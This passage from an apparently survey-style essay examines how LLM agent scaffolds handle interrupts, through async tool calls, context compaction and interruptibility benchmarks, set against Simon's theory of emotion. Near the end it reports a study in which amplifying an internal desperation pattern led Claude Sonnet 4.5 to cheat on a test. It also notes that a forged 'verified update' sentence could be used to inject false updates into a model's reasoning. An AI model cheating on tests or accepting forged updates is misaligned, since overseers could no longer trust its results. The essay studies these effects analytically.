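*Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AsyncFC, that avoids both the training and the interrupt. It immediately returns a placeholder for every tool call. The model can continue as though it had the result, and can pass the placeholder to another tool, which waits until the real value is ready. The software adds finished results to the conversation between model outputs. If the model can't continue without a result, it calls a function that waits for that result.

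The greatest possible gain in speed is

R = (T_LLM + T_tool) / max(T_LLM, T_cp)

where T_LLM is the time the model spends generating, T_tool is the total time of all the tool calls, and T_cp is the time taken by the longest chain of calls that have to run one after another. Suppose the model generates for 20 seconds and makes three calls of 10 seconds each, and the third call needs the result of the second. Ordinary calling takes 20 + 30 = 50 seconds. The longest chain takes 20 seconds and can run entirely while the model generates, so the ideal time is 20 seconds and R is 2.5.

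Real gains were smaller. On 300 programming problems, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol ran 1.4 times as fast with AsyncFC. It solved 79.3 per cent of the problems with AsyncFC and 79.0 per cent without it. Just running the calls from each model output in parallel made the agent 1.04 times as fast.

AsyncFC delivers results only in the gaps between the model's outputs, so none of them interrupts the model. The software sometimes cuts an output short, but only when it detects that the model has begun to call the waiting function. The purpose of the remaining output is already clear by then, so the software is fulfilling a request early rather than preempting the model.

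AsyncFC could still make an agent easier to interrupt. With placeholders, the model may run again within seconds of starting the ten-minute copying command, and the user's warning can be added each time it runs. This is an inference from how the system works, since Feng and colleagues designed it for speed. AsyncFC would also need a way to stop the copying.

In Google's voice model Gemini 3.8 Live, tools run in the background by default, and the developer can choose what each result does to the conversation. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* gives the example of a user who books a flight and then, before the booking is complete, asks what time it is in New York. The developer can give the result one of three labels:

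- With "WHEN_IDLE", the default, the model tells the time first and announces the booking afterwards.
- With "SILENT", the model keeps the result in its context and mentions the booking only if the user asks.
- With "INTERRUPT", the model announces the booking at once and never answers the question about the time.

The same event can join a queue, add information without prompting a response, or interrupt the conversation. If it interrupts, the model drops the old task and does not return to it. Google Cloud recommends keeping "INTERRUPT" for critical alerts, which is sensible because an event like a confirmed booking is not a good enough reason to ignore the user.

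The user can also interrupt a tool call. For payments and other irreversible actions, Google recommends making the model wait until the tool returns a result. If new input from the user arrives during the wait, the server cancels the call. By then the payment may already have gone through, so the developer's system must be able to handle a repeated request without charging the customer again.

### Running out of room

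MemGPT (2023) warns the language model when its context window is running out of space, much as hunger and thirst signal that the body is short of food and water.

Packer and colleagues divided the context window into three parts: fixed instructions, a small editable space where the model could keep important facts, and a running history of messages. The history began with a summary of older messages that no longer fitted. Outside the window, one store kept every message and another held longer texts, and the model could search both with tool calls.

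GPT-4's window at the time held 8,192 tokens. With the warning set at 70 per cent, the software inserted the warning when the input passed about 5,734 tokens. When the window was full, the software removed messages, for example half a window's worth (4,096 tokens), and wrote a new summary from the old one and the removed messages. Packer and colleagues assumed an average message of about 50 tokens, which left room for roughly 49 more messages between the warning and the removal.

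MemGPT's response to a filling context window has the same structure as Simon's example of thirst: a level rises and crosses a threshold while there is still room to act. Programmers set the threshold, and the model selected what to save. Running out of context space is far less serious than dehydration, though, because MemGPT kept a copy of everything it removed.

The warning could sometimes redirect unfinished work. MemGPT's model could make a series of tool calls before it yielded control, for instance to read several pages of search results. If the input passed 70 per cent on the third page, the model's next input included the warning, and the model could save its notes before fetching the fourth. This is partial preemption, because the model could set aside a subtask between two outputs but could also keep reading despite the warning.

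On questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 32.1 per cent with only a summary of those conversations to 92.5 per cent with MemGPT's full memory system. This comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the warning, because the agent could also search its past messages.

Claude Code and OpenClaw instead use compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter version, usually a summary. Claude Code can start compaction automatically and provides a hook event before and after it. OpenClaw can compact the conversation in the middle of a turn and then continue. With compaction, the agent no longer depends on the model to respond to a warning and save its notes in time.

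Automatic compaction in the middle of a turn is a fairly complete interrupt system. The software detects that the context window is nearly full, pauses the task between two model calls, summarizes the conversation and resumes the task. Developers set the interrupt's priority, and the model receives the shortened conversation at its next call. Compaction differs from a PDP-11/40 interrupt mainly because the PDP-11/40 restored its registers exactly, while a summary may omit something the agent needs.

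Compaction can be protected from interruption. When OpenClaw runs OpenAI's Codex agent and the user has requested compaction, Codex rejects steering during that turn, so a new message has to wait, as a masked interrupt would on the PDP-11/40.

Compaction is the scaffold mechanism most like the bodily needs in Simon's theory, but it seems no more emotional than a minicomputer's response to falling voltage.

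### The mechanisms and the six tests

The verdicts below are inferences from Simon's criteria. A row that combines several products describes what they have in common.

| Mechanism | Task under way | Noticing alongside | Measure of urgency | Preemption | Response, then drop or resume | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Yes | Only of elapsed time | No | No, goal termination | The agent moves on from the failed step | No |
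| Watchdog for another need | Yes | Yes, by a timer | Yes, a time limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheduled wake-up | Not always | Only of the time | No | At most on schedule | Yes | No |
| Queued message | Yes | Yes | No, order of arrival | No | Only after the task ends | No |
| Awaited tool result | No, it is waiting | No | No | No | The task continues | No |
| Hook before a tool call | Yes | No, a fixed checkpoint | Yes, the user's rule | No, it blocks one step | The task continues | No |
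| Waking hook or monitor | Not always | Yes | Yes, in the script | Partly, at the next model call | Yes, the model chooses | Only if someone rewrites the script |
| Ordinary steering in Copilot and OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | The sender's choice | Partly, after the current tool call | Yes, in the same turn | No |
| OpenAI steering | Yes | Yes | The sender's choice | Yes for output, no for running tools | Yes, in a new response | No |
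| OpenClaw's "Send now" | Yes | Yes | The user's click | Yes, if the tool can stop safely | Yes, in the same run | No |
| OpenClaw's "interrupt" mode | Yes | Yes | No, every message counts | Yes | Yes, it drops the old run | No |
| Gemini's "INTERRUPT" label | Yes | Yes | Yes, the developer's label | Yes | Yes, it drops the user's question | No |
| Gim and colleagues' notices | Yes | Yes | No, only the length of calls | Partly, between tokens | Yes, it usually resumes | During training |
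| AsyncFC | Yes | Yes | No | No, results wait for a gap | Yes, it continues | No |
| MemGPT's memory warning | Not always | Yes | Yes, a threshold | Partly, between outputs | Yes, if the model heeds it | No |
| Automatic compaction during a turn | Yes | Yes | Yes, a limit | Yes, between model calls | Yes, it resumes from a shortened record | No |

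## What happens when a model is interrupted mid-task

A fast warning is useful only if the model responds to it correctly. Simon's theory requires the system to respond in a way that fits the signal, then drop or resume the old task. People find resuming hard. *Souffleur* (2026) summarises research finding that a suspended goal fades while attention is elsewhere, and that people often take many minutes to return to it after an alert. A language model might resume more easily, because the record of its unfinished work is usually still in its context.

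In the experiments on mid-task interruption, the researchers chose every interruption and its timing, and nearly always put the new information directly into the model's input. The results therefore show how models respond to an interruption, but not whether they would have noticed the need for one.

### Stopping the reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models in the middle of their reasoning traces. Normally a model M takes a question q and produces a trace r and an answer a:

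M(q) → (r, a)

The researchers first let the model finish, so that they knew how long its trace was. They then kept only the first part of the trace, a fraction X between 0.1 and 0.9, added an interrupting text i and let the model continue:

M(q, r_X, i) → (r′, a′)

Here r_X is the part they kept, r′ is any further reasoning and a′ is the new answer. If a* is the correct answer, the accuracy after an interruption at X is

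A(X) = P(a′ = a*)

and the work the model does afterwards, in tokens, is

L(X) = |r′| + |a′|

The questions were 500 school word problems from GSM8K, 500 harder problems from MATH-500, the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, all from 2025. Wu and colleagues used open-weight models because companies don't let outsiders edit the reasoning of their closed models.

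The bluntest interruption was a marker that ended the reasoning, so that r′ was empty and the model had to answer at once. This is like Simon's impatience, except that someone else sets the time limit. Models generally answered more accurately when they had reasoned for longer before the interruption (higher X).

However, the models kept reasoning inside their answers, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. After an early interruption on a hard problem, the answer was sometimes ten times as long as usual. In one program, a few lines of code are followed by a very long series of comments in which the model proposes a method, finds a counterexample, writes that it is stuck and tries again. Forcing the model to start its answer in a fixed format made its mathematics answers shorter and less accurate. It made little difference in programming, where the model can still reason at length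 in comments.

The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered before reasoning. In a word problem about three people's ages, it gave the answer 12, then explained the solution step by step and arrived at 24.

### "Panic"

In a gentler interruption, the researchers asked the model to hurry but let it continue reasoning. They inserted a statement into the trace, written as if by the model, that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and that the model would finish promptly. This did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent on the AIME and programming problems.

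Wu and colleagues attribute most of this loss to what they call panic, which they define as a model ending its reasoning after using less than 1 per cent of its remaining token budget (fewer than 300 tokens out of 30,000, for example). On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B did this in 27.2 per cent of runs when the request came a tenth of the way through its trace, 30.5 per cent at three tenths and 4.6 per cent at nine tenths. In one comparison, the rate was higher for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, at 52.8 per cent, than for GPT-OSS-20B, at 30.7 per cent.

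One trace concerns a lottery with 210 possible draws, of which 115 win some prize and one wins the grand prize. Given that a player has won something, the chance of the grand prize is 1/115, and the problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 116. GPT-OSS had already reached 115 and was checking it when the request to hurry arrived. It stopped checking and derived 115 again in its answer, but wrote the final fraction as 1/105 and answered 106.

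The researchers use "panic" only as a label for stopping early, which they measured by the number of tokens the model used. Stopping early is not evidence of fear, since a student who hands in an unfinished exam when told that time is up may be calm. A simpler explanation is that the inserted passage included a promise to answer "without delay", and a model that continues the text consistently will tend to keep that promise.

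### "Self-doubt"

The third kind of interruption changed the problem. Wu and colleagues altered each original problem and wrote an update u that undid the alterations. One original problem, for example, gave a triangle two sides of length 8 and asked for its greatest possible perimeter. The altered version made the sides 10 and asked for the least perimeter, and the update corrected both. If q is now the altered problem, every update had to satisfy

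a*(q) ≠ a*(q, u)

so a model that ignored the update would get the wrong answer. The researchers also checked that the models weren't simply remembering the answers to well-known problems. Without the update, the models almost never gave the original problem's answer.

Updates that arrived late in the trace reduced accuracy by up to 60 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of the errors to "self-doubt", in which the model questions the update and carries on with the old problem. In a programming problem about a jury, the update said that scores start at 1, not 0. The model kept comparing this with the original statement, as if it had to work out which was right. GPT-OSS rarely did this.

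The name is a little misleading, because the model doubts the user's correction more than its own work. That doubt is understandable because the update appeared between two tags in the middle of the model's reasoning, although the model had been instructed to expect updates in that form.

A short addition to the trace partly solved the problem. Before the update, the researchers inserted a sentence in the model's voice saying that it had received an update from the user. After the update, they inserted "I have verified that the update is provided by the user", then a statement that the reasoning had to change and a lead-in to the new reasoning. This removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on the AIME and programming problems. A paraphrase of the added text worked about equally well.

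The added sentence described a verification that the model had not done, and an attacker could insert the same sentence before a false update. The addition makes models more likely to accept updates, but it doesn't help them decide which ones to accept.

The 60 per cent figure may also overstate the problem for agents in ordinary use, where steering usually delivers a user message rather than editing the trace. When Wu and colleagues ended the reasoning and gave the update as a user message, the models did better than with the bare update in their traces, though slightly worse than with the added sentences.

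To get some idea of how a newer closed model would behave, the researchers turned off GPT-5.4 Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thoughts in a labelled part of its answer. All three failures appeared. But the model performed far below its usual level under these conditions, so this is weak evidence about how it normally handles interruptions.

### Changing an errand on the web

An agent that acts on the world may leave a form half filled in when interrupted, whereas a mathematics problem exists only in the model's text. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a code-sharing site, a map, a shop and the shop's management system. They interrupted each task in three ways. The user supplies a detail missing from the first request in an addition, corrects a mistake in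 a revision, and withdraws an unnecessary requirement in a retraction.

The agent first carried out the original request without interruption, and the researchers counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60 per cent of those actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. Their main measure was

SR(k) = tasks completed within k actions of the message / all tasks

After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50 per cent of the tasks within 10 actions and 55 per cent within 30. The figures were about 40 and 44 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 33 and 38 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, reached about 30, 26 and 23 per cent within 30 actions. Agents that recovered mostly did so quickly, so allowing more actions helped little.

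Agents that never received the message did much worse, and almost always failed when the first request contained a mistake. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interruption, because the message also contained information the agents needed. A better comparison would give other agents the complete request at the start.

A model can read an interrupting message and still fail to carry out the change. In one example, the user asked an agent to compare the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to a university, then changed the starting point to a museum called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the change, but it leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field and uses the old route in its final comparison. In the successful run, it updates the field and recalculates the route. The agent had to find the parts of the old state that were now wrong,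 whereas an interrupted processor has to restore the state it saved.

Additions changed the average number of actions by less than one for every model, but all the models generated more text:

| Model | Average output tokens without the message | With the message | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,896 | 5,595 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,086 | 3,757 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,635 | 1,773 | 8% |
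| Qwen3 | 298 | 336 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 947 | 1,133 | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2,563 | 2,652 | 3% |

Interruptions added the most work when the model then failed. On four tasks, Sonnet succeeded without the message but failed with it, and the failed attempts took an average of 22 more actions and about 8,600 more tokens. When a model succeeded both times, it generally needed slightly fewer actions after an interruption. Zou and colleagues infer that successful agents often build on their earlier work instead of starting again.

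Opus did better when the message came later, succeeding on 47 per cent of tasks when it came a fifth of the way through and 57 per cent when it came four fifths of the way through. Sonnet did worse with the later message, falling from 47 to 42 per cent. Wu and colleagues had found that late updates did the most harm, but they may do less harm to a web agent, which could already have opened the pages it needs.

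Zou and colleagues also interrupted agents up to three times, with a mixture of additions, revisions and retractions:

| Model | No messages | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
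| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Each message gave the agent new information it needed to succeed, and this benefit could hide any disruption. The figures therefore don't rule out Simon's view that repeated interruption disrupts behaviour, though they seem to contradict it. Zou and colleagues treat DeepSeek's slight decline after the third message as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task out of 165.

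### Going back to the old task

In both of these experiments, the interruption changes the task the model is already doing. Simon's interrupts usually bring in an unrelated need, and the system may have to return to the old task afterwards. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tests this with newer programming agents, which had to resume an unfinished task after working on something else. All of them solved fewer tasks than they did without the switch, with an average drop of 11.5 percentage points.

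| Agent's model | Solved without switching | Solved after switching | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |

Models that are good at a task are not necessarily good at returning to it. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14.5 points after a switch. Claude Opus 5 scored highest without switching, at 53.5 per cent, but GLM-5.3 outscored it after a switch, so Opus must have lost more than ten points.

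Voice agents have a similar difficulty. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had five commercial agents read out five-item reports. A simulated user either asked the agent to pause or asked it a question, with 20 cases of each. The agents had instructions to finish the report afterwards.

| Agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Items left out after a pause | Items left out after a question |
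|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |

On average, the agents resumed 74 per cent of the time after a pause but only 49 per cent after a question, although they answered every question. The question gave them a second goal, and after reaching it they often failed to return to the first. Gemini usually resumed after a pause but left out 43 per cent of the items. He and colleagues point out that an agent can lose its place, like the assistant that lost track of the bus stops, if it counts speech as delivered before the user has heard it.

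These agents might sometimes have failed even without the interruption. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four voice models the same information either in the middle of a reply or after it. In 48 conversations, the models failed 92 times when interrupted and 55 times when not. Some of the failures therefore seem to come from the interruption itself rather than the difficulty of the request.

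Modi and colleagues sorted the failures in a larger set of 200 conversations into three main kinds. In 182 cases the model did not use the new information properly, such as by recommending a caffeinated drink after the user had ruled out caffeine. In 202 cases it failed to meet an earlier requirement, such as giving times in two time zones. In 131 cases it handled the interruption but abandoned the original request. Simon's theory allows a system to drop its old task, but these users still wanted the original request completed.

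None of the four models passed more than half of the conversations. They would do better in ordinary use, because the set includes only conversations in which an automatic check had flagged a failure.

### Practice and repetition

Simon predicted that practice would improve people's responses to interruptions. These experiments can't test that prediction on models, because nobody trained the models between interruptions. Wu and colleagues suggest training models on simulated interruptions, with penalties for the three failures they found. Models learned to act under time pressure in the games, which gives some reason to expect this training would work.

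General improvements in models do not replace such practice. In He and colleagues' test, GPT Realtime 2 resumed far less often than the older GPT Realtime 1.5. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline when it interrupted a model's speech with "mm-hm", after which the model should have continued from the same point. Gemini 2.5 models did so correctly in 62 to 68 per cent of cases, but the newer Gemini 3 models did so in only 13 to 32 per cent. Salimi and colleagues think that models have had too little training in this, since continuing a sentence is not inherently difficult. The results for GPT Live 1.0, a current system, support this explanation, because it resumed interrupted reports almost every time.

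The evidence on repetition is better. In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user edited the code that an agent was repairing, and the edits conflicted with the repair. The edits were small, averaging about seven lines, and the software made them when the agent reached the relevant code. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models, but by only 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 for GPT-5.5.

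For four of the models, the researchers varied the number of times they tried to make the change, and also tried making it without telling the agent. The table gives the effect on the share of 200 tasks solved, in percentage points:

| Model | One change, announced | Up to three, announced | Up to five, announced | Up to three, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −3.5 | −1.0 |
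| GLM-5.1 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | −2.5 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | −12.0 | −12.0 | −16.5 | −9.5 |

Qwen and MiniMax did worse with more interruptions, as Simon would expect, but the number of interruptions made little consistent difference to GPT-5.5. On one set of longer tasks, the average loss grew from 3.9 to 6.7 points as the number of changes rose. On another, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost about half as much with three changes as with one. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated changes helped these models find the conflict. If so, a second interruption can improve the response to the first, which Simon's account of disruption doesn't cover.

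Interruption alone did little harm. Seven models lost an average of only 0.1 points when the simulated user made changes that did not conflict with the repair. The voice models, by contrast, did worse when the same information arrived mid-reply. A likely reason is that a programming agent receives the information between commands, when it has no half-finished sentence to deal with.

Of these experiments, the unannounced changes come closest to testing whether an agent notices a conflict, because it had to discover the conflict from the code. Telling the agent about the change helped only GLM-5.1, so failure to notice can't be the whole problem. In 63.3 per cent of the failed runs that Tan and colleagues examined, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Some of those agents may have missed the conflict, while others may have seen it and deferred to the user, which is not always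 a mistake. The test was also easy, because the changes were in code that the agent was already reading or editing. An agent that passed might still miss a problem in code it had no reason to open.

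## Whose urgency is it?

Suppose a developer fixed every weakness found in these experiments, and the agent then passed all six tests. It would have an interrupt system in Simon's sense, but people could still disagree about whether that system was a component of emotion or only an alarm that somebody else installed.

The argument that the urgency belongs to the agent comes from functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a state is pain or fear because of what it does, not what it is made of. Similarly, a mechanical heart valve is a heart valve because it lets blood through in only one direction. If urgent signals redirect the agent's work as fear redirects a person's, a functionalist won't treat the signals and the fear differently just because one system consists of ordinary code and the other of neurons.

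Few authors have discussed this dispute for language-model agents, so most of the arguments here extend claims about people or older programs.

### Who designed the alarm, and who needs it

The obvious objection, as with the PDP-11/40, is that the alarm isn't the agent's own. When a scaffold stops the copying to a failing drive, it runs a developer's code to save a user's photographs, whereas an animal that stops digging because of thirst would itself die if it kept going.

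But people didn't design their own alarms either. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* describes fear as automatic and largely irresistible, because it often has to interrupt conscious thought. Evolution tuned fear for reproductive success, not happiness, and the tuning is out of date: people fear snakes and spiders more readily than cars, which are much more dangerous. In *Postscript, 1994*, the philosopher Dennett (1994) notes more generally that the process that designed human bodies primarily tracks the "interests" of genes. If an alarm counted as yours only when it was designed for your welfare, much human fear and jealousy wouldn't count.

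This reply addresses who designed the alarm, but not who needs it. A woman who can't feel heat in her hands might wear a glove that vibrates when she touches something hot. An engineer designed the glove and chose its threshold, but it protects her from burns. If the scaffold's alarm fails, the user loses photographs and the agent loses nothing obvious. Dehydration, by contrast, is bad for the body as well as its genes, even if their interests differ in other ways.

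A functionalist can answer that people also respond to needs that aren't their own. A nurse drops her paperwork when a patient's heart monitor sounds. The interruption is still hers, because she has made the patient's safety one of her goals. An agent might make the safety of the photographs one of its goals in the same way. Simon introduced real-time needs as conditions of an organism's survival, but he also credited EPAM with an interrupt, even though it didn't need to catch the next syllable to survive.

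The nurse example is a good reason to call the interrupt the agent's own, but a weaker reason to call it part of an emotion. The nurse can presumably be afraid for a patient partly because she can be afraid for herself, and the agent may not be able to be afraid for itself.

### Where the agent ends

The dispute also depends on whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model and its scaffold together. On the first reading, the scaffold's alarm comes from outside the agent, like a colleague's tap on the shoulder. On the second, it comes from inside, like a signal from the older parts of a human brain. The second reading makes more sense for an agent that acts, because without a scaffold the model has no running command that an alarm could stop.

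However, the boundary can't keep widening. If it included the user, every agent would pass the test for noticing whenever its user spotted a problem and clicked "Send now". A reasonable rule is to fix the boundary before applying the tests and include only what takes part in the agent's work from one task to the next. This rule includes the scaffold but not the user.

A monitor script that Claude writes for a single job is a harder case. The script is temporary, but Claude chose what it should look for, whereas people get their fear of spiders from evolution, not by choice. Even so, the script protects the user's photographs, so an agent can design its own alarm to serve somebody else's need.

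### An alarm that always wins

Followers of Sloman would have a different objection, that a scaffold meets no resistance when it stops a command. In perturbance, insistent thoughts keep disrupting a mind that is trying to think about something else. An alarm that always succeeds at once leaves no room for this struggle. Good timing wouldn't satisfy Sloman either. *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (Sloman, 2001) contrasts shallow definitions, which rely on such things as facial expressions, with deeper theories that link emotional states to mechanisms inside the system.

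One reply is that an alarm should take priority. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* compares weakening an interrupt until it disturbs nobody to switching off a fire alarm because it is too loud. This is compatible with the perturbance theory, although the two seem to conflict. Fear is hard to resist, and the struggle arises because the frightened person keeps deliberately trying to return to something else. A struggle therefore requires two processes that can each take control, and the PDP-11/40 had no process that would try to resume the file copy while the voltage was falling.

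Work in Sloman's own tradition also counts simple alarms as emotions. In their slides *Perturbance*, Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka list alarms as "primary emotions" and perturbance as "tertiary emotion". An alarm that always takes priority might then be a primary emotion. This makes the objection less serious for the functionalist, but it also means that the minicomputer might have had a primary emotion, since its power-failure signal was clearly an alarm.

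Language models sometimes resist a signal. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, models questioned a correction and continued with the old problem. But a struggle requires both resistance and a signal that keeps returning, and the models in those experiments received the correction only once.

### A nearly full context window

A warning that the context window is nearly full is a good test of both objections, because few of the scaffold's signals are more like thirst.

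We can test whether the agent or the task needs the space by imagining that the task is cancelled. If the user cancels a report when the context window is 95 per cent full, nothing needs the space any more, and the next task can start with an empty window. By this test, the need belongs to the task, unlike an animal's need for water, which remains even if the animal gives up on its burrow.

The functionalist can reply with a different agent. Suppose a companion program has talked to one person for months in a single context and stored nothing elsewhere. What it has learned about that person, and much of what distinguishes it from other copies of the same model, exists only in that context. It would need context space beyond any one request. But a campfire also needs wood to keep burning, and nobody thinks the fire has a stake in burning. The companion would have a stake in continuing only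 if its own priorities favoured that, and a developer could build it without any such priority.

Whether the model can resist an interruption depends on the design. Automatic compaction gives it no choice. The model could ignore MemGPT's warning, but the warning did not become more insistent each time it was ignored.

Suppose instead that the software repeats the warning after every tool call. The window holds 100,000 tokens, and the warnings begin at 70,000. Each call and its result take 500 tokens, so without warnings the agent would have room for 60 more calls. If each warning takes 100 tokens, and the model uses another 150 to decide to ignore it, every call takes 750 tokens and the agent has room for only 40. The warnings and the decisions to ignore them take up a third of the remaining space. This is at least the beginning of a perturbance, because the warnings keep taking the agent's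 attention after it has decided to go on.

The repeated warnings create a struggle but don't change who needs the space. An agent could therefore meet either objection without meeting the other.

### Emotion modules that wait their turn

Some developers give their agents a component they call emotion. If that component could make an agent drop an unfinished task, it would be a better candidate for Simon's mechanism than an alarm in the scaffold, because it would be part of how the agent makes decisions.

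Buscaroli and Tamburini (2026), in *Feeling First, Speaking Second*, built a conversational agent at the University of Bologna. Each time the user says something, the program calls a language model in five phases. It interprets the remark, updates a description of the agent's mood and goals, plans a strategy, writes a private emotional reaction, and finally composes a reply from the plan and the reaction.

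In one test, the agent played Mario, an innocent worker under police interrogation. His private reactions were panicked ("I am terrified, where is my wife?"), but his plan was to cooperate, and his replies were too calm. Two other language models scored how well the replies combined plan and feeling, giving an average of 3.50 out of 5 for the interrogation and 4.20 for a therapy session with a different character. The averages come from only four conversations, so the difference is weak evidence, but the transcripts fit Buscaroli and Tamburini's explanation that the program made its plan before it generated the fear and lacked "a mechanism for the emotion to override the plan".

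Mario also completed every one of his concrete goals, such as giving an alibi and asking for a lawyer. The program takes these goals in a fixed order and starts each one only after the previous one has succeeded or failed. This is goal termination, and it applies however terrified Mario is. Buscaroli and Tamburini propose to put the emotional reaction before the plan, so that a terrified agent can't plan to be calm. This would give emotion more influence over each reply, but the agent would still run the whole cycle once per remark, so if the officer shouted halfway through, Mario wouldn't notice until his next turn.

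Ma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent*, gave emotion more authority. They simulated six food-delivery riders for 30 days. A change in a rider's emotional state is the only thing that can change what the rider wants most, which may be income, health or social rank. Two of the three quantities that make up the emotion are

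pleasure = *k*ₚ × (income now − income before)

arousal = *k*ₐ × (stamina now − stamina before)

and the third depends on the rider's rank by income. Arousal therefore measures how fast stamina is changing, not how little is left. A fall from 80 to 75 produces the same arousal as a fall from 15 to 10, although the second rider is close to collapse. Simon's drives depend on the level, which is a better guide to urgency.

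These riders accepted fewer orders than riders using other decision methods, which Ma and colleagues say gave too little weight to health. Emotion thus affected which tasks the riders took on, but it didn't stop a task they had started. When it is time to sleep, a rider must first deliver the order in hand.

In a third design, urgency changes how carefully the agent thinks. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose an agent with needs such as competence, less uncertainty and care for the user. For each possible action, the agent combines a quick preference with a considered one:

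preference = λ × quick + (1 − λ) × considered

λ = σ(α × urgency + β × arousal − γ × need for careful thought)

σ is again the S-shaped function, and α, β and γ are weights. Suppose all three weights are 1, and the quick and considered preferences for comforting the user are 0.9 and 0.2. If the user is in crisis, with urgency 2, arousal 1 and a need for careful thought of 1, then λ is 0.88 and the combined preference is 0.82. If urgency and arousal are 0 and the need for careful thought is 2, λ is 0.12 and the combined preference falls to 0.28.

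The formula takes urgency into account, but the agent applies it only once per cycle, to choose its next action, and doesn't stop the action already under way. Mikeda and Goertzel use "emotion" only for how the agent evaluates an action afterwards, which is too late to interrupt it. They suggest that a robot could run a bodily loop in parallel with its conversation. That loop would be a better place for an interrupt, but they have not worked it out in detail.

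Other designs differ mainly in when emotion can influence the agent. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey, describes a planner in which an "emotion selector" in effect reorders a queue of subtasks. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) uses polling in its simulated crowd. A person's emotion changes only when a language model reassesses it, typically every 3.5 seconds.

*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) comes closest to Simon's mechanism. In its simulation, emotions select whole activities. Fear and disgust make a character flee, anger makes it fight, and sadness makes it rest. How long an emotion lasts depends on its intensity. For example, a joy of 0.67 lasts 40 steps. Fear would work as an interrupt if it could stop a character halfway through another activity, and the character could naturally return to that activity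 when the fear expired.

### Desperation inside a model

A model can contain something related to emotion even if its developer didn't add it. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from the Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, summarises a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues. The researchers gave the model stories about emotions and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. The fear pattern, for instance, grew stronger as the dose of Tylenol taken by a person in a text rose to a dangerous level. When the researchers strengthened the desperation pattern during a test, the model began to cheat.

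An internal state can therefore change a model's priorities. The goal had two criteria, passing the test and doing so honestly, and desperation seems to have weakened the honesty criterion. Simon's gentleman might likewise eat his roast beef with his hands if he were starving.

But he would still be eating his dinner, and the model was still taking its test. It changed its method without leaving the task for a more urgent one. The researchers also induced the desperation pattern themselves, so the model didn't have to detect a problem. The result would be closer to an interruption if the pattern grew stronger on its own when something went wrong, and the model then put the test aside to deal with it.

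It is also unclear whose emotion such a pattern represents. The overdose in the text threatened the person who took it, not the model. When a text had several characters with different emotions, the model represented each character's emotion separately. So a strong fear pattern doesn't imply that the model has detected a danger to itself.

Emotional text can influence an agent even without any change to its internal activity. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that emotional context can alter a series of decisions even when nobody is trying to attack the model.

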